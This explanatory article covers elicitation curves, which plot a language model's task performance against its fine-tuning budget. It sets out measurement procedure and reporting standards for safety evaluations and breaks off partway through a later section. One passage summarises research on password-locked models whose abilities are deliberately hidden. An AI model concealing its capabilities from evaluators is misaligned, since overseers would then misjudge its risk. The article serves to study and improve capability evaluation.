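# Elicitation curves: measuring a language model's capability as performance against fine-tuning budget

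## What is an elicitation curve, and why report one instead of a score?

An elicitation curve is a graph of how well a language model performs a task against how much training it has had on that task. The horizontal axis shows the training budget, usually as a number of worked examples, and the vertical axis shows the score on a test not used in training. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, which evaluators do here by training it a little further. Evaluators more often report a capability as a single score, such as 62 percent on a benchmark, which is one point on the curve.

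The difference matters because a low score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it has the ability but doesn't use it when simply asked. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) cites numerous cases in which people drew latent abilities out of models, sometimes long after the models' release.

### Fine-tuning and its vocabulary

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training it on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a much smaller set of examples from one task. Each example pairs an input, such as a question, with the output the evaluator wants.

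Training works through the examples in small groups called batches. For each batch, the training program compares the model's predictions with the desired outputs and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Each adjustment is a step, and one full pass through the examples is an epoch. With 1,000 examples in batches of 50, an epoch takes 20 steps. Three epochs take 60 steps but use the same 1,000 examples.

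Fresh and repeated examples should therefore be counted separately. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, distinguish a curve over the number of examples, where the available information grows, from a curve over iterations, where the learner gets more out of a fixed set of examples. *Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models Considering Score Variance* (2024) fine-tuned two Japanese-language models on between 1 and 10,000 sentences, once with a single pass and once with enough repetition to bring the total to 1,000, so that a set of 10 sentences was used 100 times. On the question-answering dataset JSQuAD, repeating just 1 or 10 sentences raised the scores. Reporting "ten examples" without the number of passes therefore omits something that changes the result. The term training-signal budget refers to whichever quantity the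 evaluator limits, examples or steps, and from here on it means examples unless the text gives another unit.

Evaluators measure the outcome on a held-out test, a set of items kept out of training. A model can memorise the answers to its training examples, so a score on those would show little about the task in general. The zero-shot score is the held-out score of a model that has not been trained on the task and sees no solved examples in its instructions. A few-shot score comes from a model whose instructions include a handful of solved examples, which can help but don't change its weights.

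### What a single score leaves out

Reporting a zero-shot score means choosing a fine-tuning budget of zero. Researchers often leave this choice unstated, but a different budget could lead to different conclusions. For example, two models with the same score before fine-tuning can score very differently after training on a hundred examples.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, give good evidence of such gaps. They took checkpoints (copies of a model saved at successive moments of its original training) from OpenLLaMA models of three sizes and tested them on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and MMLU, an exam across 57 subjects. With few-shot prompts, every checkpoint below a certain level of general ability scored close to random guessing, and scores began to rise only above that level. Fine-tuning gave the same pattern, but the rise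 began at weaker checkpoints. Two checkpoints that both score at chance when prompted can therefore differ after fine-tuning, because a checkpoint between the old and new starting points of the rise will score clearly above chance while a weaker one stays near it. With more fine-tuning data, the rise began at even weaker checkpoints, so which models look different from each other also depends on the budget.

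A second set of measurements holds the model fixed and varies the task. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks with up to 5,000 examples each. On three of the tasks the model had the same zero-shot accuracy, 0.25:

| Task | Zero-shot accuracy | Best accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.25 | 0.65 |
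| Counting objects in a sentence | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Reasoning about the order of events | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The model reached 1.00 on the last task with only 800 examples, which was all the task had. Across the full set of tasks, zero-shot accuracy predicted poorly how early the model improved. The rank correlation was about −0.31, where −1 or 1 would mean that one ranking completely determined the other. These are differences between tasks for one model, so they support the comparison of models only indirectly. Je and Raffel also counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly, so part of the early gain may come from the model learning the answer format, which is a real but fairly trivial obstacle to a good zero-shot score.

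Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain why such cases should worry a safety evaluator. A model's zero-shot performance can be the same whether an ability is latent or absent. People with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a latent ability, whereas teaching an absent one takes more information. The abstract of *Bits That Count*, an empirical study of the same distinction, reports that a single example can in many cases unlock a large fraction of a model's maximum performance.

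*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is a claim about one testing configuration. The audit cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that changing the elicitation method made much more difference than changing the model version on certain autonomous tasks.

### The definition

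Let M be the model, S_b a random set of b training examples, T the training procedure and P the performance on the held-out test. The elicitation curve is then

f(b) = E[ P( T(M, S_b) ) ]

where E denotes an average over the random draw of examples and over the chance elements of training, such as the order in which the examples arrive. The formula reads from the inside outwards. The evaluator draws b examples, fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on them, and scores the result on the held-out test. Repeating this with new draws and averaging the scores gives an estimate of f(b). At b = 0 there is no training, so f(0) is the zero-shot score.

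Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define an algorithm's learning curve as its expected error after training on n examples, and they warn that the result from a single training set may be far from that expectation. With ten examples, one lucky draw could make a weak model look strong, which is why the elicitation curve reports an average. The elicitation curve changes their definition in two ways. It records performance instead of error, so it rises as the model improves. The evaluator also holds the algorithm and data fixed and varies the model, whereas machine-learning researchers usually compare several algorithms on the same data. A gap between two curves then reflects a difference between the models, at least to the extent that the training procedure suits both equally well.

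On this view, the statement "the model has the capability" is incomplete without a level of performance and a budget. Model M has the capability at level p within budget B if f(b) ≥ p for some b ≤ B. This definition is meant to leave open whether the training revealed the ability or taught it.

The made-up scores below illustrate these consequences for two hypothetical models. Each score is the share of held-out questions that the model answers correctly.

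| Fine-tuning examples | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (invented) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Model B (invented) | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

An evaluator who tests the models only without fine-tuning finds that both can hardly do the task. Fine-tuning on 10 examples raises A's score to 0.40 and barely changes B's. A is still well ahead at 100 examples, but B is ahead at 1,000 and leads by 0.28 at 10,000.

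Suppose a score of 0.50 counts as being able to do the task. Model A reaches it within 100 examples, and B reaches it somewhere between 100 and 1,000. If the threshold is 0.70 instead, B reaches it by 1,000 examples and A never does in the measured range. These differences, which can't be read from the zero-shot column, mean that someone worried about a hobbyist with 100 examples should examine A more closely, while someone worried about a well-funded group with 10,000 should focus on B.

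There are three common ways to summarise such a curve as a single number. The score at a budget is the curve's height at one fixed budget. At 100 examples, it is 0.55 for A and 0.30 for B. The budget to target is the smallest budget, measured or interpolated, at which the curve reaches a stated performance. For a target of 0.50, the smallest measured budget is 100 examples for A and 1,000 for B. The normalised area is the average performance over a stated range of budgets, calculated on a stated budget axis, either linear or logarithmic.

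A curve takes more training runs than a single score. Je and Raffel note that measuring every budget from 1 to 5,000 examples would take 5,000 runs per task, so they settled for seven budgets between 50 and 5,000. Even the small invented table would need four runs for each model, and more if they were repeated to average out luck. The Alignment Forum post *when does capability elicitation bound risk* notes that developers who elicit by prompting can evaluate many capabilities with one "helpful-only" model, a version trained to help with any request. Developers who fine-tune have to start again for each dangerous task. The extra work is a fair objection to drawing curves for everything, but a weaker one where it would be dangerous to conclude wrongly that a model can't do a task.

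### From learning curves to elicitation

The idea of plotting performance against practice comes from psychology. Viering and Loog trace it to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 reported how many repetitions a person needed to memorise lists of meaningless syllables as the lists grew longer. He tested recall of the same material the person had practised. Machine-learning researchers usually want to know about new material, so the modern learning curve plots performance on unseen data against the size of the training set. Viering and Loog name Foley as possibly the first to use this kind of curve in an experiment. Frank Rosenblatt used the term in his 1958 work on the perceptron, an early neural network, but for what they call a training curve, which tracks performance during training. Many neural-network papers still use "learning curve" in that sense.

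For most of this history, researchers used the curve to judge learning algorithms or to decide how much data to collect. *oLMpics* (2019) used it to find out what a language model had already encoded before any fine-tuning. Its researchers suspected that zero-shot tests were unfair to models because the test questions were worded differently from the original training text. They therefore trained on small sets, mostly of 62 to 4,000 examples, and averaged the results over several runs. They also froze the model's internal representations and trained only a small network on top of them. They assumed that a model whose representations suit the task would need few examples to adapt to the wording. They reported the highest accuracy on each curve, along with a weighted average that favoured the smallest budgets, where performance best reflects what the model had encoded beforehand. This method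 is very close to an elicitation curve, although *oLMpics* did not use that term and was not concerned with dangerous abilities.

Work on capability evaluations introduced the safety concern. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) observed that simple prompting often fails to bring out everything a model can do, and asked when fine-tuning succeeds. They deliberately hid abilities in models and found that fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to bring them out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limits the number of parameters that training may change, and reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap under study.

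No single document establishes the elicitation curve as the standard way to report a capability. The case for it has to be pieced together from research on learning curves, on what a model's representations contain, on description length (which measures learning in bits) and on elicitation itself. Much of that research was done for other purposes. For example, Je and Raffel wanted to help practitioners decide how many examples to label, and Snell and colleagues wanted to forecast what future models would be able to do.

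Existing reporting guidance does not require an elicitation curve. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, requires at least a list of the elicitation methods used and asks developers to describe any fine-tuning, so a developer could comply by reporting one score per test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a developer's framework that names fine-tuning as an elicitation method and promises to match the resources of likely attackers. The reviewers gave the framework 75 percent on the relevant criterion and said it could add specifics, such as the computing power used for fine-tuning. Without such a figure, readers cannot place even one point on the curve's horizontal axis. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, writes that the field must still establish shared elicitation practices,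 with common tools and norms.

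## How is the curve measured, and how much does it depend on who does the training?

f(b) is an average over every possible draw of b examples, and no evaluator can train that many models. Evaluators instead estimate it at a handful of budgets, from a few training runs at each. Mohr and van Rijn call these budgets anchors. The curve between anchors is interpolated. The estimate at each anchor depends on the training data, the training settings and how the evaluator picks the result to report.

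### The procedure

The steps below combine practices from several studies.

1. Fix the task, the scoring rule and the test set before any training, and use the same test set at every budget. The test items should differ enough from the training examples that memorising the latter doesn't help. One task in Talmor and colleagues' *oLMpics* is to say which of two people is older. The researchers trained on ages between 43 and 120 and tested on ages between 15 and 38.
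2. Choose budgets spaced by a constant factor, and include zero. The series 10, 32, 100, 320 and 1,000 multiplies the budget by about 3.2 each time. Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, started at 10 examples and increased the number roughly exponentially, because scores tend to level off when there is a lot of data.
3. Shuffle the pool of training examples and take the first 10, the first 32 and so on. These sets are nested random subsets: each contains all the smaller ones.
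4. Start again from the same original model at each budget. The 100-example model should not be the 32-example model with some extra training.
5. Choose the training settings using validation data, which are labelled examples kept apart from both the training set and the test set. The settings, called hyperparameters, include the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and the number of passes through the examples.
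6. Repeat the training with new shuffles and new random seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a run.
7. Score the chosen models on the test set, average the scores at each budget and report an interval around each average.

Researchers need to choose the smallest budget carefully when the model is strong. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on a yes-or-no version of the MMLU exam through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The service required at least 10 examples, and 10 were enough for an accuracy of 0.92. A curve that began at 50 examples would have missed most of any rise in accuracy.

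Nested subsets make neighbouring points easier to compare. If an evaluator drew the 10-example and 32-example sets separately, a difference in score could come from the extra 22 examples or from a luckier draw. But with nested subsets, an unusually helpful or unhelpful first ten examples stay in every larger set. Errors at different budgets are therefore correlated, and a smooth-looking curve can be too high or too low along much of its length. To average out this effect, each repetition needs a new shuffle. An evaluator comparing two models should use the same shuffles for both.

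Hyperparameter tuning matters because settings that work well for one model may work badly for another. Je and Raffel used the same settings throughout, with a learning rate of 0.00001, batches of 32 and at most 500 steps, which makes their study easy to reproduce. But they also applied these settings to a Mistral and a Qwen model, and on some tasks fine-tuning did not raise those models above their zero-shot scores. Either the models had no further capability to elicit on those tasks or they needed different settings. Tuning the settings separately for each model, with the same number of trials for each, would help distinguish these explanations.

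Validation examples also need labels, and at small budgets they can outnumber the training examples. For a reading task with 969 examples, Le Scao and Rush set aside 50 for development and trained on as few as 10 of the rest, so that point on the curve requires 60 labelled examples. Je and Raffel capped the validation set at a fifth of the training size, which leaves at most 10 items at a budget of 50. For a model that answers 60 percent of questions correctly, accuracy on 10 questions has a standard error of about 0.15, which is too large to choose between similar settings. Je and Raffel reduced this problem by choosing settings by validation loss, a graded measure of how far the model's predictions are from the desired outputs. Mallen and Belrose count both training and validation examples towards the labelling budget, which is better if the budget is meant to represent what a real trainer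 would have to collect.

Small budgets also need more repetitions. When Je and Raffel repeated their runs with two other seeds, the median difference in a task's accuracy was about 0.03 at 50 examples and 0.01 at 5,000. Mallen and Belrose used three seeds for most of their MMLU runs and seven when the smaller of two training stages had 10 examples or fewer.

An interval should cover two kinds of chance, the luck of the training run and the luck of the test questions. With R runs scored on the same m questions, a rough standard error for the average score p is

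SE ≈ √( s²/R + p(1 − p)/m )

where s is the standard deviation between runs. Take four runs with s = 0.05, a test of 500 questions and an average score of 0.60. The standard error is then about 0.033, and an interval of two standard errors runs from 0.53 to 0.67. More runs shrink only the first term. Even with unlimited runs, 500 questions leave a standard error of about 0.02. Many papers print the standard deviation across seeds beside a score, but that describes how far single runs scatter, and it leaves out the choice of test questions.

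Because of this repetition, Le Scao and Rush needed 1,892 training runs and about 1,800 GPU hours for one model of 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

### Why examples and steps give different curves

Mohr and van Rijn note that if training on a fixed set of examples continues until it no longer helps, the curve over steps typically levels off at the value that the curve over examples has for a set of that size.

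With a batch size of one, 100 passes over 10 examples take 1,000 training steps, and so does one pass over 1,000 examples. Both runs update the weights equally often, but with very different amounts of information. In Banking77, one of the tasks that Je and Raffel used, the model sorts bank customers' questions into 77 categories. Ten examples can illustrate at most ten of those categories, however often the trainer repeats them. A model that can already sort such questions may need the examples only to learn the answer format, in which case ten repeated examples could work nearly as well as a thousand different ones.

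For a fixed number of training steps, repeating examples can even work better than adding new ones. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers trained Olmo3-7B and Qwen3-8B on long written-out reasoning, holding the number of steps constant and varying the number of distinct examples. They tested the models on competition mathematics and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. In every setting, the models did better with fewer examples and more passes.

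*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports evidence for the opposite policy. Its experiments used 10,000 or 15,000 examples and made one, two or four passes through them. More examples lowered the loss on validation data, but four passes were not the best choice even with the larger sets. By then the models had begun to overfit, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. Further passes also damaged other abilities. On one dataset, Qwen3-8B's score on an instruction-following test fell from 0.73 after two passes to 0.34 after eight. An elicitation curve for the training task alone would not show this drop.

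The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because they trained on different kinds of task, and one measured accuracy on reasoning problems while the other measured loss. Neither supports using the same number of passes for every curve. The second study also found that a model with 1.7 billion parameters overfitted sooner than the models with 8 billion on the same 5,000 examples, so giving two models the same number of passes can put one at a disadvantage.

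A fixed number of passes also causes trouble at small budgets. With batches of 32, one pass through 50 examples takes only two steps. The model has barely trained by then, so a poor score would be weak evidence of what 50 examples can do. The 500-step limit in Je and Raffel avoids this by allowing up to 250 passes through 50 examples but only about three through 5,000. Training stops earlier if the validation loss stops improving.

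Training once on 10,000 examples and testing checkpoints after 10, 100 and 1,000 of them saves work, but the checkpoint after 1,000 examples is not the model that a separate run on 1,000 examples would produce. One reason is that trainers commonly change the learning rate during a run. Je and Raffel's schedule raises it over the first tenth of training and then gradually lowers it towards zero. In a single pass through 10,000 examples, the rate would peak after the first 1,000. A separate run on 1,000 examples would end with the rate near zero, so its last adjustments to the model would be very small. It could also make several passes over the data and use settings chosen for that number of examples.

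Checkpoints from one run share a single shuffle and seed, so their agreement isn't evidence that the curve is accurate. They often understate the performance that training on a small dataset can reach, though they may also overstate it. Checkpoints work better when the budget is a number of steps on a fixed dataset. They measure that curve fairly directly, and the main complication is the learning-rate schedule.

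### The "best so far" rule

Measured curves sometimes dip. A model might score 0.55 after 100 examples and 0.52 after 320, through overfitting, badly chosen settings or chance. Je and Raffel replace the lower score with the best one from any smaller budget. In symbols, they plot

g(b) = max of f(b′) over all measured b′ ≤ b

and this curve can never fall. Their reason is practical: someone who has 320 examples and gets a better model from 100 of them would simply use the 100. Le Scao and Rush also report the best performance reached with a given amount of data or less. The rule fits the definition of capability given earlier, which asks whether the model reaches level p at some budget no larger than B. It can also hide a dip that points to a fault in the training, so the evaluator should publish the original points as well.

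The rule inflates the curve when the evaluator picks the maximum using test scores, because each score includes some chance error and the highest score tends to have a favourable one. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 0.60 at each of seven budgets, so the extra training adds nothing, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the evaluator takes the best of four runs at each budget and then applies the rule, the curve will, on average, start at about 0.62 and rise to about 0.64 because of chance error alone. If the evaluator instead averages the four runs before applying the rule, the curve will, on average, start at 0.60 and end at about 0.61.

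Some differences between runs are real, since one seed may produce a better model than another. A person trying to misuse a model could train it several times and keep the best version, so the best of four runs is reasonable to report for some purposes. The evaluator should then choose the run on validation data and score only that run on the test set. This keeps any real advantage of the chosen run without rewarding it for lucky test answers. The main figure in Le Scao and Rush shows the best of four runs at each budget, so its scores aren't what one should expect from a single attempt.

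### Control curves

Even a carefully measured rise in performance does not show how much the original model contributed, because fine-tuning can teach a simple task to a model that knew nothing about it. A control curve, measured by giving a comparison model the same training, gives an idea of how much the training contributes on its own.

*oLMpics* is an early example of this method with language models. Talmor and colleagues gave models such as BERT and RoBERTa sentences with a missing word and a set of possible answers. They compared the fine-tuned models with a baseline without the same original training. They also ran two controls that changed the input. One removed nearly all the words, so that a question comparing the ages of a 24-year-old and a 55-year-old became just the two numbers with a blank between them, and the answers "older" and "younger" became "blah" and "ya". The other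 replaced a few key words with nonsense. If a model learns the task just as well from the altered input, its knowledge of language can't explain its success.

The table shows percentage accuracy on two of the researchers' tasks. The final column is the average fall in accuracy along the curve, weighted toward small budgets, when they removed the language.

| Task and model | Zero-shot | Best on the curve | Baseline's best | Average fall without language |
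|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing ages, RoBERTa-Large | 98 | 100 | 79 | 51 |
| Comparing ages, BERT-WWM | 70 | 100 | 79 | 15 |
| "Always" or "never", RoBERTa-Large | 14 | 55 | 56 | 5 |
| "Always" or "never", BERT-WWM | 10 | 57 | 56 | 3 |

On the age task, both models eventually answer every question correctly. RoBERTa-Large could nearly do so before fine-tuning, and without the language its accuracy falls to chance. BERT-WWM depends much less on the language, which suggests that it learned part of the task during fine-tuning. The second task is to choose a word such as "always", "sometimes" or "never" for statements like "a chicken has horns". Fine-tuning raises RoBERTa-Large from 14 to 55 percent on this task, but the baseline reaches 56 percent with the same examples, so the original training seems to have contributed very little. On four of the eight tasks in the study, all the language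 models did poorly compared with the controls.

The controls sometimes give conflicting results. In a task about finding an object with two given properties, RoBERTa-Large reached 87 percent accuracy and the baseline reached 49, but removing the language lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by only 4 points on average. Talmor and colleagues concluded that it was hard to say whether the ability existed before fine-tuning.

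The choice of control also matters. The *oLMpics* baseline already contained some information about words, because it used GloVe vectors, which are numerical representations of words derived from a large body of text. It reached 80 percent on a task with synonyms and antonyms. For a modern model that writes long answers, a copy with random weights would be an uninformative control, because a thousand examples would hardly teach it to write a sentence. A weaker pretrained model would be a more demanding comparison, but it might share some of the ability under test.

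### How far the trainer can move the curve

The discussion so far has treated the training procedure as something to carry out properly and hold constant. But competent trainers can make quite different choices, and some of these change the curve substantially.

One choice is which labels to use. Mallen and Belrose assigned an imaginary price of 1 dollar to each high-quality label and 10 cents to each weak one, which came from a small model and was often wrong. They trained Llama-3 8B first on weak labels and then on high-quality ones, changing how they divided a fixed budget between the two. Averaged over five tasks, the best division was

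- all weak labels with 64 dollars or less
- a mixture with 256 to 512 dollars
- all high-quality labels with 1,024 dollars or more.

With $64, 640 unreliable labels were more useful than 64 reliable ones. The prices don't include the 8,000 correct answers used to train the small model that produced the weak labels. Still, the result shows that a trainer who insists on expert labels may get a lower curve at small budgets than one who accepts cheaper labels.

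The best mixture also depends on the model. On MMLU, even 1,024 high-quality examples did not reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, whereas 256 brought out most of what the 70B version knew. Mallen and Belrose infer that, for a given budget, smaller models benefit more from a larger number of labels. An evaluator who used only a few expert labels for both models would therefore overstate the gap between them.

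Adding two solved examples to the instructions during fine-tuning required hardly any extra data and raised accuracy from 70 to 75 percent at a budget of 65 dollars. At 4,097 dollars, it raised accuracy only from 87 to 88 percent. Choosing to label the examples the model was least certain about made little difference at most budgets.

Trainers can also get more from each expert judgement. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) reports a tenfold reduction in the expert judgements needed to train Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a plan for the first experiment in an AI alignment research project. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, stood in for the human expert. In the standard procedure, the researchers used its numerical scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. They trained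 on up to roughly 100,000 samples, each a plan graded by Opus 4.5, and Haiku 4.5 gained 18 points.

In the more efficient procedure, the expert also wrote out the reasons for its scores. The researchers fine-tuned a second copy of Haiku to reproduce these gradings, used that copy to grade new plans during training, and regularly got fresh feedback from the expert. Haiku gained just as much with a tenth of the expert samples. Graders trained on the scores alone were much less robust.

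The size of the saving depends on the setting. When Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, they needed a third of the usual samples to match the full gain, and recovered about 80 percent of it with up to 20 times fewer samples. The method saves expert judgements but not necessarily computing, since the second model has to grade many outputs. No human expert took part, and the researchers had to decide by hand where to cut off the standard run, which defined the full gain. Even so, a tenfold saving makes a large difference to an elicitation curve, shifting it left by a factor of ten. If the saving applied to Model B in the invented table above but not to Model A, B would already lead at 100 examples instead of only from 1,000.

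How the trainer presents the task can also matter. Le Scao and Rush trained RoBERTa once with a new output layer that chose between categories, and once with each item put into a sentence with a gap for the model to fill with an ordinary word. They then measured the horizontal distance between the two curves, averaged over the range of scores that both reached. On MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the sentence format needed about 3,500 fewer training examples. It needed about 280 fewer on a smaller task of the same type, and it did worse than the output layer on a task about word meanings.

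Le Scao and Rush tested where this advantage came from by replacing answer words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names. On MNLI, the format with names was still worth about 3,350 examples, so the meaning of the answer words explained little of the advantage. On a dataset with only 250 examples, using names removed most of the advantage. Switching between sensible sentence formats usually made less difference than changing the random seed.

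In one chess experiment, the prompt format mattered even after fine-tuning. *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024) fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model, to choose good moves. The model received the game so far either as one block of standard chess notation or as a series of chat messages with one move each. Before fine-tuning, small changes in the instructions also affected how often the model made illegal moves. Fine-tuning largely removed those differences among the single-block versions, but the move-by-move versions remained clearly worse. A related OpenAI model that continues text instead of chatting made illegal moves in at most about 0.25 percent of cases, and none of the fine-tuned chat models matched that rate.

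The post's original title was *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, which commenters said went too far. They asked how many examples the model would need to adapt to the unfamiliar format. They also suspected that OpenAI's service used LoRA, a method that trains only a few added parameters, and one pointed out that an unlucky seed can spoil a run. These objections are fair. The experiment compares formats using the same training data and doesn't trace a curve for each, so the gap might close with more examples. The difference was also less clear in the quality of the moves than in their legality. The experiment is good evidence that one fine-tuning run can miss an ability, but weak evidence that fine-tuning in general would.

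### What a report must state

An elicitation curve therefore depends on both the model M and the training procedure T, and can be written as f(b; M, T), where b is the number of training examples. The best performance anyone could get from the model with b examples is the maximum of f over all procedures, which no evaluator can measure. Apart from chance error, a measured curve lies at or below that maximum. A high curve therefore shows that the model can be trained to that level, but a low curve may only reflect the procedure used.

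Readers can judge how much weight a low curve deserves if the report states:

- the exact starting model, including its version and whether it is a chat model
- the source of the training examples, who or what labelled them, how the evaluator selected them and the format in which the model saw them
- the number of distinct examples at each budget, the number of passes, the batch size and whether the budget includes validation data
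- the training method, whether it changed all the weights or only some, the learning-rate schedule, and how many settings the evaluator tried for each model
- whether each point comes from a separate run or from a checkpoint
- the number of runs per point, whether they used new examples or only new seeds, and what the interval covers
- whether the graph shows the average or the best run, whether it uses the "best so far" rule, and which data decided the choice
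- the test set, its size and the scoring rule, with the zero-shot score in the same format
- the control curve, with the same details for the comparison model.

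## When has a curve stopped rising, and can the rest be predicted?

Model A in the invented table scores 0.60 after 1,000 examples and 0.62 after 10,000. An evaluator might stop there and report that fine-tuning raises the score to about 0.62 at most. That claim is stronger than a report of any single score on the curve, because it covers budgets nobody has tried. To support it, the evaluator needs a definition of "stopped rising" and some reason to think the curve won't start rising again.

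### Defining the saturation point

The saturation point is the budget beyond which further training adds less than a stated tolerance. For a curve measured up to a largest budget B, with a tolerance ε, it is

b* = the smallest measured b for which f(b′) − f(b) < ε at every larger measured budget b′ ≤ B

Model A saturates at 1,000 examples with a tolerance of 0.03 and at 100 examples with a tolerance of 0.10. Model B rises from 0.75 to 0.90 over the last two budgets, so it doesn't saturate before the largest budget under either tolerance. The largest budget always meets the definition because no measurement comes after it, so a "saturation point" there only means that the evaluator stopped measuring. A usable statement includes the saturation point, the tolerance and the largest budget tested, as in "the curve saturates at 1,000 examples, to within 0.03, over budgets up to 10,000."

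Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, describe two other rules researchers use to decide when to stop adding data. One is to stop when the curve becomes too flat. The other is to fit a formula to the curve, estimate the score it would approach with unlimited data, and stop when the model is close enough to that score.

The slope rule depends on the units. If a score rises by 0.05 every time the budget doubles, the gain per extra example halves at each doubling and soon looks negligible, even though the curve still rises steadily on a logarithmic axis. Setting the tolerance per doubling, or per tenfold increase, is safer. The second rule is only as reliable as the fitted formula, which can be very uncertain.

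### Why two level points prove little

Chance can make a rising curve look flat. In the earlier example of four runs per budget with a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between two budgets has a standard error of about 0.035 from the training runs alone, so two identical scores are compatible with a real rise of 0.07.

The curve may also fall before it rises. Loog and Viering collect cases in which more data makes a learner worse, even on average. In "peaking", the error rises to a maximum and then falls as more data are added. In "dipping", performance is best at a finite amount of data and never returns to that level. Dipping requires that no model the learner could choose is exactly right, and that training optimises something other than the test score. The second condition is normal in fine-tuning, where training reduces the loss but the evaluator measures accuracy. Most of their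 examples are small classifiers, although researchers have also seen peaks in deep networks. These examples don't show that language models often behave this way, but a level or falling stretch doesn't prove that the rise is over.

A level stretch can have at least three causes, and each calls for a different check.

- **The task has run out of room.** If 5 percent of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores about 0.95. Reading the remaining errors usually shows this.
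- **The training method has reached its limit.** A different learning rate, more steps or better labels may lift the whole level.
- **The rise has paused.** Only larger budgets can settle this, though a graded measure such as the loss may keep improving while accuracy stands still.

If performance still levels off at the same point after all these checks, the model itself is the most likely limit, at least up to the largest budget tried. Evaluators should be slow to draw this conclusion, because they rarely try many training methods. For example, *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) shows that mixing data from the original training into the fine-tuning gives better results, a change most evaluators would not think to make.

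### Thirty tasks and one model

Je and Raffel's curves for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct show how much the point where a curve levels off can vary. Their 30 tasks are mostly classification and multiple choice, in fields including law, medicine and finance. They rescaled each task's scores so that 0 is the zero-shot score and 1 is the best attainable score, taken as the higher of human performance and the model's best fine-tuned result.

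Accuracy jumps with the first 50 examples on some tasks, while on others it hardly moves until some larger budget and then climbs quickly. The normalised area under the curve, measured here on a logarithmic budget axis, is close to 1 when the gain comes early and close to 0 when it comes late.

| Task | Zero-shot accuracy | Best after fine-tuning | Normalised area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting indirect answers | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
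| Spotting reports of drug side effects | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Choosing the right order of adjectives | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Tracking objects as people swap them | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| Telling valid arguments from invalid ones | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Deciding if a word has the same sense twice | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.19 |

The zero-shot score is also a poor predictor of when a task will improve. The model starts at almost the same accuracy on adjective order and word senses, but one improves early and the other late. The same is true of drug side effects and arguments. Someone who tested the argument task only with small budgets could have concluded that fine-tuning doesn't help, even though the model eventually gets 99 percent right with larger ones.

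Averaged over the tasks, the curve does level off:

| Fine-tuning examples | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain in accuracy | 0.155 | 0.233 | 0.322 | 0.360 | 0.400 | 0.412 | 0.415 |

These figures must be gains over the zero-shot score, not raw accuracy as Je and Raffel label them, because average accuracy across the tasks rises from about 0.49 to 0.91. The first 50 examples produce more than a third of the eventual gain, and the first 1,000 produce almost nine-tenths. Doubling the budget from 5,000 to 10,000 examples adds almost nothing.

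Two things weaken the conclusion that 5,000 examples are enough. Training was limited to 500 steps, only about one and a half passes through 10,000 examples, so the curve may level off partly because of the training method. Also, only half the tasks had 10,000 examples.

The average also has exceptions. On MMLU and on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, the model stays at roughly 75 percent of human level or below even with 10,000 examples. The model may have a limit below human level on these tasks, or it may need far more data. Je and Raffel point out that using human performance as the maximum can overestimate where a model will saturate.

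### Format levels off before reasoning

A single score often combines several skills that improve at different speeds. This matters for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a language model learns almost everything it knows in its original training and that later training mostly teaches style and format. If so, performance should stop rising after a small number of examples.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested this in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* with Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models. They used base models, which have had only the original training, because developers have probably already fine-tuned the chat versions on similar tasks. They fine-tuned the models on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, as far as each dataset allowed, and tested them on mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

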